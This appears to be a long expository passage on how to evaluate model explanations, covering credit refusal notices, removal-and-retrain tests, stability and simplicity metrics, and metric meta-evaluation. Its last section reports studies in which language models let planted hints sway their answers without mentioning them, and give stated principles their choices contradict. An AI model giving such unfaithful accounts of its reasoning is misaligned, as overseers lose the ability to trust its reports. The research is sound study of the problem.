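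Their argument rests on narrower evidence than its wording may suggest. They say the eight measures share one standard of accuracy, the model's scores on different inputs, but their framework only admits measures that use those scores. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must trace the model's internal computation would reject that standard. Shanklin and colleagues mention this view as a possible rival, but they can't refute it by surveying measures that all compare scores.

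### A credit notice that omits the most useful reason

The three choices have practical consequences when a lender names a few reasons for a refusal, as American law requires. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure by Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference between their scores among the applicant's risk factors. It switches the factors one by one from the reference values to the applicant's, and each factor's share is its average effect on the score over all possible orders. The refusal notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

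In Shanklin and colleagues' example, an applicant has a short credit history, uses much of the available credit (high utilization), has paid late (delinquency) and has had many lenders check the file (inquiries). The score is the log-odds of default, so adding 4 multiplies the odds by about 55. The combination of short history and high utilization adds 4, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

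Short history is credited with the whole 4 in the half of the orders where it comes after high utilization, and with nothing in the rest. Short history and high utilization therefore each have a share of 2, so a two-reason notice lists delinquency (3) and inquiries (2.5) instead. But correcting either short history or high utilization alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. Suppose the applicant's score is 3.5 above the cut-off for approval. Correcting the utilization figure alone would get the loan approved, while correcting delinquency or inquiries alone would not. If the utilization figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

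The measures for rationales also give conflicting results for this notice. The total difference from the reference is 9.5. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the applicant corrects both named factors, and sufficiency is the fall when the applicant corrects all the other factors.

| Factors in the notice | Average share (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
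|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 2.75 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Short history, delinquency | 2.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Short history, high utilization | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |

Delinquency and inquiries come first on average share and on sufficiency, but comprehensiveness prefers a notice with one member of the pair.

Shanklin and colleagues also give a counterexample to ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking gives both factors zero, even if the penalty is the largest in the applicant's file. Dividing the joint effect between them would at least include both in the list of reasons. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who ranks reasons by shares needs to justify doing so, but they offer no replacement rule. A bank could still count how often, in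 past refusals, the notice left out a single correction that would have led to approval.

They are firmer in favouring a reference profile just above the pass mark, because a refused applicant wants to know what separated the application from an approval. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every variable. A notice based on that profile might name a factor on which the applicant was already good enough to pass.

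### Inputs unlike the training data

All the tests so far run the model on altered inputs, which may be unlike anything it was trained on. Few people write "great bad", and few photographs contain thousands of grey dots. In a credit model, replacing one value at a time can produce a 19-year-old with 25 years of credit history. When the score falls on such an input, the model may have lost information it needs, or it may be behaving erratically because the input is unusual.

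Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much removing pixels lowers accuracy by making images unfamiliar to the network. They used ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network that correctly classified 76.7% of test images from the large ImageNet collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information, and the original network lost accuracy largely because the inputs were unfamiliar.

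Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), is to retrain after every removal. The evaluator computes a heatmap for every image in the training and test sets and replaces the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour. The evaluator then trains a new network from random weights on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If the explanation method is good, removing the pixels it scores highest should reduce accuracy a lot, or at least more than removing random pixels does.

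By this standard, three popular methods (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) generally did worse than choosing pixels at random on all three image collections, although they had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of a heatmap, did far better than random.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three collections, which produced 540 altered datasets. They trained on each dataset five times, for 2,700 runs in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, because even those 120 runs were too many for ImageNet. Retraining a credit model on a table of past loans should take much less computation.

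ROAR also tests retrained networks, whereas an explanation describes the original one. If two features carry the same information, the original network may have used only one of them, but a retrained network can use the other when that one is removed. Accuracy then stays high, and a correct explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing features at several levels, because accuracy should fall sharply once every feature carrying that information is gone. Even then, ROAR gives one accuracy figure for a method over a whole dataset, so a loan officer can't use it to check whether a particular explanation is right.

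Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps before running ROAR. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it cannot add information about the model and should not improve the result of a sound test. In 81 comparisons across datasets, methods and levels of removal, one kind of blurring improved the average ROAR result 74 times and another 76 times. Blurring improved results even more often under ROAD, a later variant designed to remove some of ROAR's biases.

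The probable reason is the shape of what the evaluator removes. Song and colleagues removed half of each photograph in a set of bird images. A retrained network still identified 71% of the birds when the removed pixels were chosen at random, because a missing pixel resembles its neighbours, but accuracy was 28% when a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither choice of pixels depended on the model. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a hint of this effect, when smoothing one method's heatmaps brought its ROAR results level with those of Grad-CAM. Hooker and colleagues observed that their two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so shape may also explain part of the difference in their results.

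Song and colleagues also construct a simple case in which ROAR scores the wrong explanation higher. There are two features, each a coin flip, and the correct label always equals the first. Suppose a bad model relies on the second. A correct explanation identifies the second feature, but when that feature is removed, a retrained model can still predict every label from the first, which is the worst possible ROAR result. An explanation that identifies the first feature, whatever the model does, gets the best result because the retrained model can then only guess. ROAR measures whether an explanation identifies the features that are informative in the data, which may not be the ones the model uses.

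Removal tests can still be informative with the right controls. Random blocks are a better comparison for a smooth heatmap than random pixels, and Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry each method's heatmaps are alongside its ROAR results. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because removing scattered pixels removes so little information. If a method outperforms others when removed pixels are replaced with black but not when they are replaced with blur, its advantage probably came from the choice of replacement.

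### Data with a known answer

Artificial data with a known answer can be used to check fidelity tests as well as explanation methods. Hooker and colleagues used such data to check ROAR. They generated examples with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label, and fitted a simple linear model. They then removed features according to the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, as in the ordinary deletion test, accuracy fell quickly, which wrongly suggested that the ranking was good. With retraining, as in ROAR, accuracy held until all 12 were gone and informative features began to be removed, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

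The result is not clear-cut, because the "correct" ranking describes the data, not the fitted model. Hooker and colleagues' formula adds a shared source of noise to all 16 features. The 12 uninformative features are suppressors, like the application date in the payday example, because a linear model can use them to subtract the noise from the other four. So at least some of the fall without retraining probably reflected the model correctly. A benchmark that marks all suppressors as unimportant will penalise a method for accurately describing a model that uses them.

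Duplicate features also make it impossible to determine the correct attribution from the data alone. Suppose an evaluator generates loan data in which income alone decides the outcome, then adds a column with the same income in another currency. A model can be perfectly accurate using either column or a mixture of both, so high accuracy shows that it learned the rule but not which column it uses.

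The evaluator can avoid this by writing the model as a formula instead of training it, but even a readable model can have several correct explanations. In the toy bank's credit example, the short history should score 2 if the explanation divides up the total and 4 if it predicts the effect of one correction. The benchmark's designer must pick one of these scores, and so decides which of the two tasks every method has to do.

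Known-answer tests are most useful for exposing specific failures. If a bank suspects that its model combines history and utilization, it can build a small model with that interaction and test its explanation method on it. If the method gives both factors zero, it has failed, whichever claim the bank intended. Passing shows that the method can handle one interaction of known form, which is weaker evidence about a network trained on real loans, where the number and form of interactions are unknown.

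## Measuring stability and simplicity, and checking the metrics

Besides fidelity, evaluators can measure whether an explanation is stable, is simple, highlights a particular region, and depends on what the model learned. Most of these measurements take little compute. But each can give an excellent score to an explanation that contains no information about the model, so evaluators need to know which bad explanations score well on each metric.

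### Stability

Two common measures compare the explanation of an input *x* with explanations of slightly different inputs *x′*. Here *φ(x)* is the list of attribution scores for *x*, and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers.

maximum sensitivity = largest ‖*φ(x′)* − *φ(x)*‖, for *x′* within a distance *r* of *x*

local Lipschitz estimate = largest ‖*φ(x′)* − *φ(x)*‖ / ‖*x′* − *x*‖, for the same *x′*

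Lower is better for both. The software tries a random sample of *x′* because it can't try every one. Some evaluators report the average change instead of the largest, but *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) argues for reporting the maximum as well, because one large change can matter in high-stakes uses even when the average is small.

The toy bank's applicant earns 30,000 and has missed one payment, so the contributions are +6 and −3. Suppose *x′* may differ by up to 1,000 in income, which is 0.1 if the bank records income in units of 10,000. The income contribution changes by at most 0.2, so maximum sensitivity is 0.2 and the local Lipschitz estimate is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. If the bank recorded income in single units of currency, the estimate would be 0.2 / 1,000 = 0.0002. If the explanation gave the rule's weights (+2 and −3) instead of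 the contributions, both measures would be zero, because the weights are the same for everyone. All these explanations are correct, so a stability score is hard to interpret without knowing the units and what the attribution measures.

A correct explanation may be less stable than a constant heatmap, which is perfectly stable because it is the same for every image and every model. Suppose the bank ignores missed payments for anyone who earns at least 30,000. A missed payment takes three points off an applicant who earns 29,900 and none off one who earns 30,100, so a correct attribution has to jump between them. A method that smoothed out the jump would get a better stability score but mislead at least one of the applicants.

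### Simplicity

The simplest measure of complexity is a count of the features with a non-zero score. Bhatt and colleagues' measure uses entropy instead, which also takes account of how evenly an explanation spreads its scores:

complexity = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* = |*φᵢ*| / Σ|*φⱼ*|

Each *pᵢ* is a feature's share of the total attribution, ignoring its sign. The applicant's scores of +6 and −3 give shares of 2/3 and 1/3 and a complexity of 0.64. Two equal shares would give ln 2, or 0.69, and a single feature would give zero. The maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of features, which is 2.3 for ten columns of loan data and 10.8 for the pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable.

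The count and the entropy can rank explanations differently. An explanation with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 uses four features and has an entropy of 0.17. One with two shares of 0.5 uses two features but has an entropy of 0.69. Neither measure detects an explanation that names one arbitrary feature. If a program attributed every refusal to the applicant's postcode, its explanations would be as simple as possible by both measures, even if the bank's model did not use postcodes.

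### Localisation

Besides the overlap formula, there are two popular ways to compare a heatmap with an outlined region. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline. Relevance mass accuracy measures how much of the attribution does:

relevance mass accuracy = sum of *φ* inside the outline / sum of *φ* over the whole image

A uniform heatmap, which gives every pixel the same score, does well when the outlined area is large. If a dog fills 70% of a photograph, the uniform heatmap has a relevance mass accuracy of 0.70, and a randomly chosen pixel counts as a hit in the pointing game 70% of the time. If a tumour fills 2% of a scan, the same heatmap's relevance mass accuracy is 0.02. The evaluator should therefore report the uniform heatmap's result beside that of the heatmap being tested.

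### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018. The evaluator computes a heatmap, replaces the network's trained parameters with random ones, usually layer by layer, and computes the heatmap again:

randomisation score = similarity( *φ* from the trained model, *φ* from the randomised model )

The similarity might be measured as a correlation, and a lower value is better. A method that only traces the edges of objects fails, as it should. But a program that draws new random noise each time passes, because any two of its heatmaps have a correlation of about zero.

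The result also depends on details that papers may not mention. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) lists research on three of them: how evaluators normalise the heatmaps, in what order they randomise the layers, and how they measure similarity. For instance, if randomisation flips the sign of every score in a heatmap, the original and new heatmaps have a correlation of −1, but an evaluator who drops the signs before comparing them will find them identical.

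Running all the tests together removes many bad explanations, but not all of them:

| Explanation | Stability | Simplicity | Localisation, if objects are central | Randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same bright patch at the centre of every image | Perfect | Good if the patch is small | Good | Fails |
| Fresh random noise | Fails | Poor | No better than chance | Passes |
| One central pixel, which a program picks by adding up the network's parameters | Perfect | Perfect | Good | Passes |

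The program in the last row ignores the image, so its explanation stays the same when the input changes. Randomising the parameters changes their sum and therefore the pixel it selects. Only a fidelity test would show that the pixel is worthless, because removing it barely changes the output. None of the other tests can replace a fidelity test, so it is important to know whether fidelity tests work.

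### Checking a metric by disturbing its inputs

Metrics, like explanations, are hard to evaluate because nobody knows the correct score for a real network's explanation. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) test metrics indirectly with software called MetaQuantus. They assume that a metric's score should stay the same after a slight disturbance, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, but should change after a severe one that changes the class.

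MetaQuantus disturbs either the image, by adding random noise to the pixels, or the network, by multiplying its weights by random numbers close to 1 (for a slight disturbance) or widely scattered (for a severe one). It recomputes the explanations and their scores several times, and then calculates four numbers from 0 to 1:

- the average *p*-value of a test for a systematic difference in scores after a slight disturbance, where a high value means no sign of one
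- one minus the same *p*-value after a severe disturbance
- how often an explanation method keeps its rank after a slight disturbance
- how often an explanation's score gets worse after a severe disturbance

The metric's overall score is the average of the four. Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on ImageNet with three explanation methods. The last two columns of the table below show their average results for disturbed images and disturbed networks.

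| Metric | Property | Overall score | Ranks kept after slight disturbance | Scores worse after severe disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping (a deletion curve) | Fidelity | 0.70 | 71% | 72% |
| Parameter randomisation | Randomisation | 0.70 | 96% | 63% |
| Sparseness (inequality of the scores) | Simplicity | 0.64 | 87% | 53% |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Stability | 0.62 | 91% | 46% |
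| Maximum sensitivity | Stability | 0.61 | 93% | 23% |
| Random logit (comparison with another class's explanation) | Randomisation | 0.60 | 95% | 51% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | Localisation | 0.58 | 76% | 47% |
| Entropy | Simplicity | 0.56 | 100% | 17% |
| Pointing game | Localisation | 0.54 | 92% | 11% |
| Faithfulness correlation | Fidelity | 0.48 | 34% | 51% |

None of the ten came close to a perfect score of 1. The worst result is probably the 34% for faithfulness correlation. After a disturbance too slight to change the prediction, this metric's rankings of three explanation methods were no more consistent than chance, since a random shuffle would leave each method in the same rank a third of the time.

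Other low scores are less worrying. A *p*-value averages about 0.5 when there is no systematic difference, so a metric with some randomness should score about 0.5 on the first of the four numbers, and eight of the ten scored between 0.39 and 0.59. Such a metric would have an overall score of about 0.88 even if it were otherwise perfect. Entropy scored only about 0.2 on the first number, although slight disturbances never changed its rankings. The disturbances presumably shifted its scores by small but consistent amounts, which few users would care about.

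The fourth number depends on the debatable assumption that explanations get worse when the image or the network is badly disturbed. In one of the two tests, maximum sensitivity changed clearly after severe disturbances, but its score got worse in only 2% of cases, so the explanations had mostly become more stable. MetaQuantus counts this against the metric, even though a correct measure of stability should show it. The assumption is doubtful for fidelity too, because a method can accurately describe a badly disturbed network.

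Large outlined regions could explain why the localisation metrics reacted so little. Hedström and colleagues give the same explanation, and found that these metrics reacted more on a set of images with smaller outlined regions. They also stress that MetaQuantus tests reliability, not validity, so a metric could behave consistently under every disturbance and still measure the wrong thing.

### Checking a metric on cases with a known answer

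Testing a metric's validity requires explanations whose quality is known in advance. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, took them from decision trees, which reach an output through a series of checks on single features. The trees estimated a number from artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, in two datasets of 52,000 images each, one with black backgrounds and one with textured backgrounds. For every image, the researchers recorded which pixels the tree had checked and scored each by its impurity reduction, or how well the check on that pixel had sorted the training examples. They regarded these explanations as perfectly faithful, so they expected any sound metric to give them perfect scores.

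| Metric | Expected | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

(The faithfulness estimate is a correlation that removes one region at a time. Region perturbation is the average fall in the output as the evaluator removes regions in order of importance.)

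Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four metrics is reliable enough for real use, but the values they expect for a perfect explanation are open to question. The largest possible label in the data is about 0.92, so the tree's output could hardly fall by 1 on average, however good the explanation. Infidelity is designed for scores in the units of the output, and impurity reduction has different units. Even the correlations need not be perfect. A question in the tree may have sorted the training examples very well, yet both answers may lead to the same output for a particular image. The pixel it tests then has a high score in the "perfect" explanation, but changing that pixel has no effect on the output.

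The difference between the two datasets is better evidence. The authors used the same kind of tree and explanation on both, but faithfulness correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.30 when the backgrounds were textured. They attribute the drop to unfamiliar inputs, because a black patch is less conspicuous on a black background than on a textured one. Whatever the cause, a score of 0.5 on one set of images cannot be compared with the same score on another.

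In *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024), the same team, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, tested two stability metrics, maximum and average sensitivity, in two opposite situations. They first used a decision tree's own explanations again and expected a sensitivity of zero, and both metrics came out at exactly zero. They then replaced the explanations and predictions with random noise and expected a score of 1, their value for a complete lack of stability. Maximum sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity 0.010, so pure noise apparently scored as almost perfectly stable on both metrics.

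Passing the tree test proves little, because a metric that always returned zero would also pass. The noise result is strange, because by the published formula two independent noise heatmaps of 128 × 128 pixels should be about √(2 × 16,384) = 181 apart, and maximum sensitivity is not capped at 1. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to the small neighbourhood from which the metric draws its altered inputs, but a smaller neighbourhood would not make fresh noise resemble earlier noise. Scaling is another possible cause. If the software divided the distance by the norm of the input, pixel values of around 128 would turn 181 into about 0.011. In that case the metric did react to the noise, and the mistake was to read 0.011 as a good score. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by always running a stability metric on random noise to see what a very bad score is on that dataset.

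### Do the metrics agree with one another?

Researchers can also check whether metrics meant to measure the same property rank explanation methods in the same order. In an example from Hedström and colleagues, one fidelity metric ranked the plain gradient first of three methods and another ranked it last. Researchers have known about such conflicts for years. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues proposed three sanity checks for fidelity metrics and, according to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, judged two of the metrics unreliable. Larger comparisons followed, including the 2023 M4 benchmark and a study of image models by Klein and colleagues, which Dembinsky and colleagues list as covering 20 metrics.

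The newest comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 explanation methods, 17 metrics, eight datasets and four models that read documents such as receipts and forms. It computes Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two metrics produce the same ranking and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

Five of the fidelity metrics correlated strongly with each other: faithfulness correlation, the faithfulness estimate, sufficiency and two measures based on removal curves. Sensitivity-N, which compares summed attribution scores with changes in the output, correlated moderately with them, at roughly 0.5 to 0.65. Three measures of simplicity, including entropy, correlated with each other at 0.54 to 0.66. A fourth, effective complexity, was almost uncorrelated with them. The authors expected this because effective complexity requires running the model on altered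 inputs, while the other three are calculated from the explanation alone.

Infidelity and monotonicity agreed with none of the other fidelity metrics. Monotonicity checks whether the model's output changes steadily in one direction as the evaluator works through the ranked features. It gives 1 if the output never reverses and 0 otherwise, and nearly every explanation got 0. If each of 100 steps had a 5% chance of a small reversal, fewer than 1% of explanations would pass. Infidelity values were nearly identical for 11 of the 13 methods. Saifullah and colleagues consider both metrics unsuitable for their setting, but they used a version of infidelity that adds noise directly to the inputs, so their verdict on infidelity may not apply to versions that remove whole words or patches.

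Agreement between metrics is weaker evidence than it looks, because metrics can share a bias. In *DocXEval*, the metrics that remove features replaced them with the same neutral values that the explanation methods used. Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall. It may well be, but these metrics measure the effect of removing features, which is very close to what occlusion itself calculates. The correlations also describe rankings of methods over many documents, and sufficiency can agree with removal curves on those rankings but conflict with them on a particular explanation.

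### Noise or a different quantity

When two metrics disagree, one may be noisy, or they may measure different things. Repeating each metric on the same explanations helps to show which is the case. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) reports repeating the measurements 100 times on 256 images. For each image, the signal-to-noise ratio is the squared mean of the 100 results divided by their variance. A metric that averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a ratio of 0.16 / 0.04 = 4. The study also compares the variance between repeats with the variance between images. If the two are similar, most of the apparent differences between images are due to chance.

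A standard formula from psychological testing shows how much disagreement noise can explain:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A metric's reliability is the correlation between its results on two separate runs. If metric A has a reliability of 0.25 and metric B has 0.81, their observed correlation will be about 0.45 even if they measure the same thing. Averaging more runs, or drawing more random subsets in each, can fix this. But if both reliabilities are 0.95 and the correlation is still 0.1, more runs won't help, because the metrics are measuring different quantities. That is legitimate when they interpret an explanation's claim differently, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness do. Monotonicity in *DocXEval* has a different problem. Repeating it would give the same zeros each time, so it would look consistent but provide almost no information.

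### Settings that favour one method

Most metrics have settings, such as the size of the subsets or the replacement for removed features, and researchers often accept several values as reasonable. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) warns that an evaluator can cheat by searching these values for the one that maximises a single method's score or most improves a favoured method's position against its rivals. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* repeats the warning and adds that the manipulation may be unintentional.

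With the invented review "great, not bad", changing only the subset size can reverse the ranking of two attributions. Attribution A gives the words their single-word effects from the earlier example (0.1, 0.5 and 0.2). Attribution B gives them 0.65, 0.15 and −0.05. Each pair of these values adds up to the effect of removing those two words together.

| Faithfulness correlation | Removing one word | Removing two words |
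|---|---|---|
| Attribution A | 1 | −0.47 |
| Attribution B | −0.47 | 1 |

The size of the subsets determines which attribution scores better, and either choice is defensible. The effect was smaller in *DocXEval*, where faithfulness correlation ranked the methods very similarly whether 20%, 40% or 60% of the features were removed.

Saifullah and colleagues also chose replacement values by a rule that did not depend on which explanation method would benefit. They replaced random features with each candidate value, at four levels of removal, and kept the value that reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that every candidate removes information, so any extra drop in performance probably comes from inputs that are unfamiliar to the model. The rule could also favour a value that leaves some information behind, but it prevents an evaluator from picking the value that makes a favourite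 method look best.

### Choosing and reporting metrics

A bank that wants to evaluate its explanations could proceed as follows:

1. Take the claim from the purpose statement and choose a fidelity metric that tests it. Add stability or simplicity only if the recipient needs them, and say why.
2. Write down the settings, and the score or comparison that will count as a pass, before computing any results.
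3. Run each metric on bad explanations: a constant one, random noise and a single arbitrary feature. If one of them does well, report this and add a test that it fails.
4. Build a small model with a known rule and write out the explanation that is correct for the chosen claim. Check that the metric prefers it to a version with deliberate errors.
5. Repeat the metric on the same explanations, and increase the number of samples until the differences between methods are clearly larger than the differences between runs.
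6. Repeat the comparison with other reasonable settings. If the winner changes, report that there is no clear winner.
7. Publish every metric that was run, with its formula, direction, settings, software version and spread of results, alongside the scores of the bad explanations. Keep fidelity, stability and simplicity as separate figures, because in an average, a very simple explanation could make up for being false.

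## Testing explanations written in words

Most of the metrics above need a score for each part of the input, which an explanation in words doesn't provide. Written explanations come in two main kinds. In the first, a language model gives reasons for its own answer, either in a short justification or in its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. In the second, engineers use a language model to write a short description of what a component inside a network responds to, such as "names of rivers". Both kinds read fluently even when they are false.

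Many researchers accept a model's chain of thought as a true account of its reasoning. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to make a model interpretable. In medical AI, 16 of 42 papers did so.

### The planted-hint test

An evaluator can't look up a language model's real reasons, but can supply one and see whether the model reports it. The test has three steps:

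1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, check whether the stated reasons mention the professor.

The score is the share of changed answers whose reasons mention the hint. Unchanged answers don't count, because the hint probably made no difference and there was nothing to report.

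The test goes back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as suggested answers swayed language models that never mentioned those cues in their chains of thought.

Suppose the bank screens loan applications with a language model, which approves 200 of them. The evaluator adds the line "The branch manager expects a refusal" to each, and the model refuses 50. Its reasons mention the manager in 20 of those 50, a score of 40%. But any extra line might change the decision in a borderline case. When the evaluator instead adds an irrelevant line about the scanning date, the model refuses 10. So the manager's line may account for only 40 of the 50 refusals, and if all 20 mentions are among those 40, the score is 50%. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) makes a similar correction for each question. It divides the share of cases in which the reasons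 reveal the added text's influence by the minimum share that the text must have caused, which for the bank gives 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the broadest recent study, tested 12 models that anyone can download on 498 exam questions with six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five kinds given as text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the chain of thought as openly relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

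An influential 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found much lower rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition, and that the model may have been updated between the two studies. A score from this test therefore depends on the wording and the judge as well as the model, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a property of the model alone.

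Young also scored the same cases with a second procedure. It searched for telltale words such as "professor", counted any match as disclosure, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three judge models.

| Hint | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
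| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint probably arises because mentioning a hint is different from relying on it. A chain of thought that notes the professor's opinion and then argues for the same answer on other grounds passes the word search. Claude Sonnet 4's task was to classify whether the answer depended on the hint. The models' ranking also depends on the procedure. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by word search and panel, but seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4. Young did not check either procedure against human labels.

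The result also depends on which text the evaluator reads. A simple word search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but he only asked the model to select an answer, so a brief final answer without reasons isn't much evidence of concealment. The gap still matters to the bank because applicants may see only the final text, and a good score for the chain of thought doesn't measure the quality of that text.

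Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests which depend on tricking a model become less informative as models become harder to trick. For example, if a hint changes only three answers, only three sets of reasons can be scored. Planted hints also don't show how often a model's stated reasons mislead in normal use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but still showed some unfaithful reasoning.

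### Missing reasons and false ones

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the planted-hint test doesn't distinguish false reasons from incomplete ones. A few sentences can't cover everything that influenced a network's output, so a chain of thought might leave out the hint and still describe part of what the model did.

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result with three small models. At least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then put the failures through other tests, one of which replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was using the text. The idea comes from Lanham and colleagues, who in 2023 cut short or reworded the reasoning of Claude models, or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied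 a great deal between tasks. In many of Zaman and Srivastava's settings, more than 20% of the chains that had failed the hint test passed the three-dots test, and in one setting 60% did.

The paper's best evidence comes from an experiment that gave a model the original question without the hint, along with the chain of thought it had written when the hint was present. That chain of thought did not mention the hint, but it still made the hinted answer more likely, so part of the hint's influence had passed through the written reasoning. This counters the claim that the reasoning has no effect on the answer, but it is less reassuring for a loan officer, because the reasons in the bank's case would cite the applicant's income while carrying the branch manager's influence.

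Another of Zaman and Srivastava's arguments is weaker. They sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one response in *k* would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the chance reached almost 0.9 at *k* = 16, while for hints in metadata it barely rose in any of the small models. They take the rise as a sign that the stated reasons were incomplete, and the difference between hints as evidence that the rise isn't just luck. But random mentions could produce both results. A model that mentions the professor at random in 13% of its responses would reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89, and one that almost never mentions metadata would stay near zero. The measure also doesn't match what an applicant would see, since an applicant receives only one explanation.

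### The counterfactual test

An evaluator can ask whether the reasons help a reader predict what the model will do next, instead of checking for one known influence. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A model says that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader will then expect it to say that starfish swim. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

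*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced this test with two measures. Precision is how well the reader's predictions match the model's answers, and generality is how far the explanation applies beyond the original question. The procedure is forward simulation, and the reader is usually a second language model, although *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models.

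A reader can often do well without any explanation, because similar questions tend to get the same answer. Mayne and colleagues therefore have the reader make each prediction twice, with and without the reasons, and calculate:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the reader sees the bank model's decision on one application and has to predict its decision on a similar one. If the reader gets 70 of 100 predictions right without the reasons and 79 with them, errors fall from 30 to 21, so the gain is 9 / 30 = 0.3.

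Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs came from real records, such as those of heart patients or employees, and differed in at most two features. With five other models as readers, gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%, but 5% to 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning they led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

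Questions drawn from real records are realistic, but they can fail to expose a false explanation. Suppose the bank's model relies on postcode but its explanation cites income. If the two usually change together in the bank's records, a reader who believes the explanation will still predict the model's decisions better than a reader who has none. A question that changed only income would reveal that the explanation is false. Mayne and colleagues fairly criticise single changes for missing how features combine, so an evaluator would do well to use both kinds of question.

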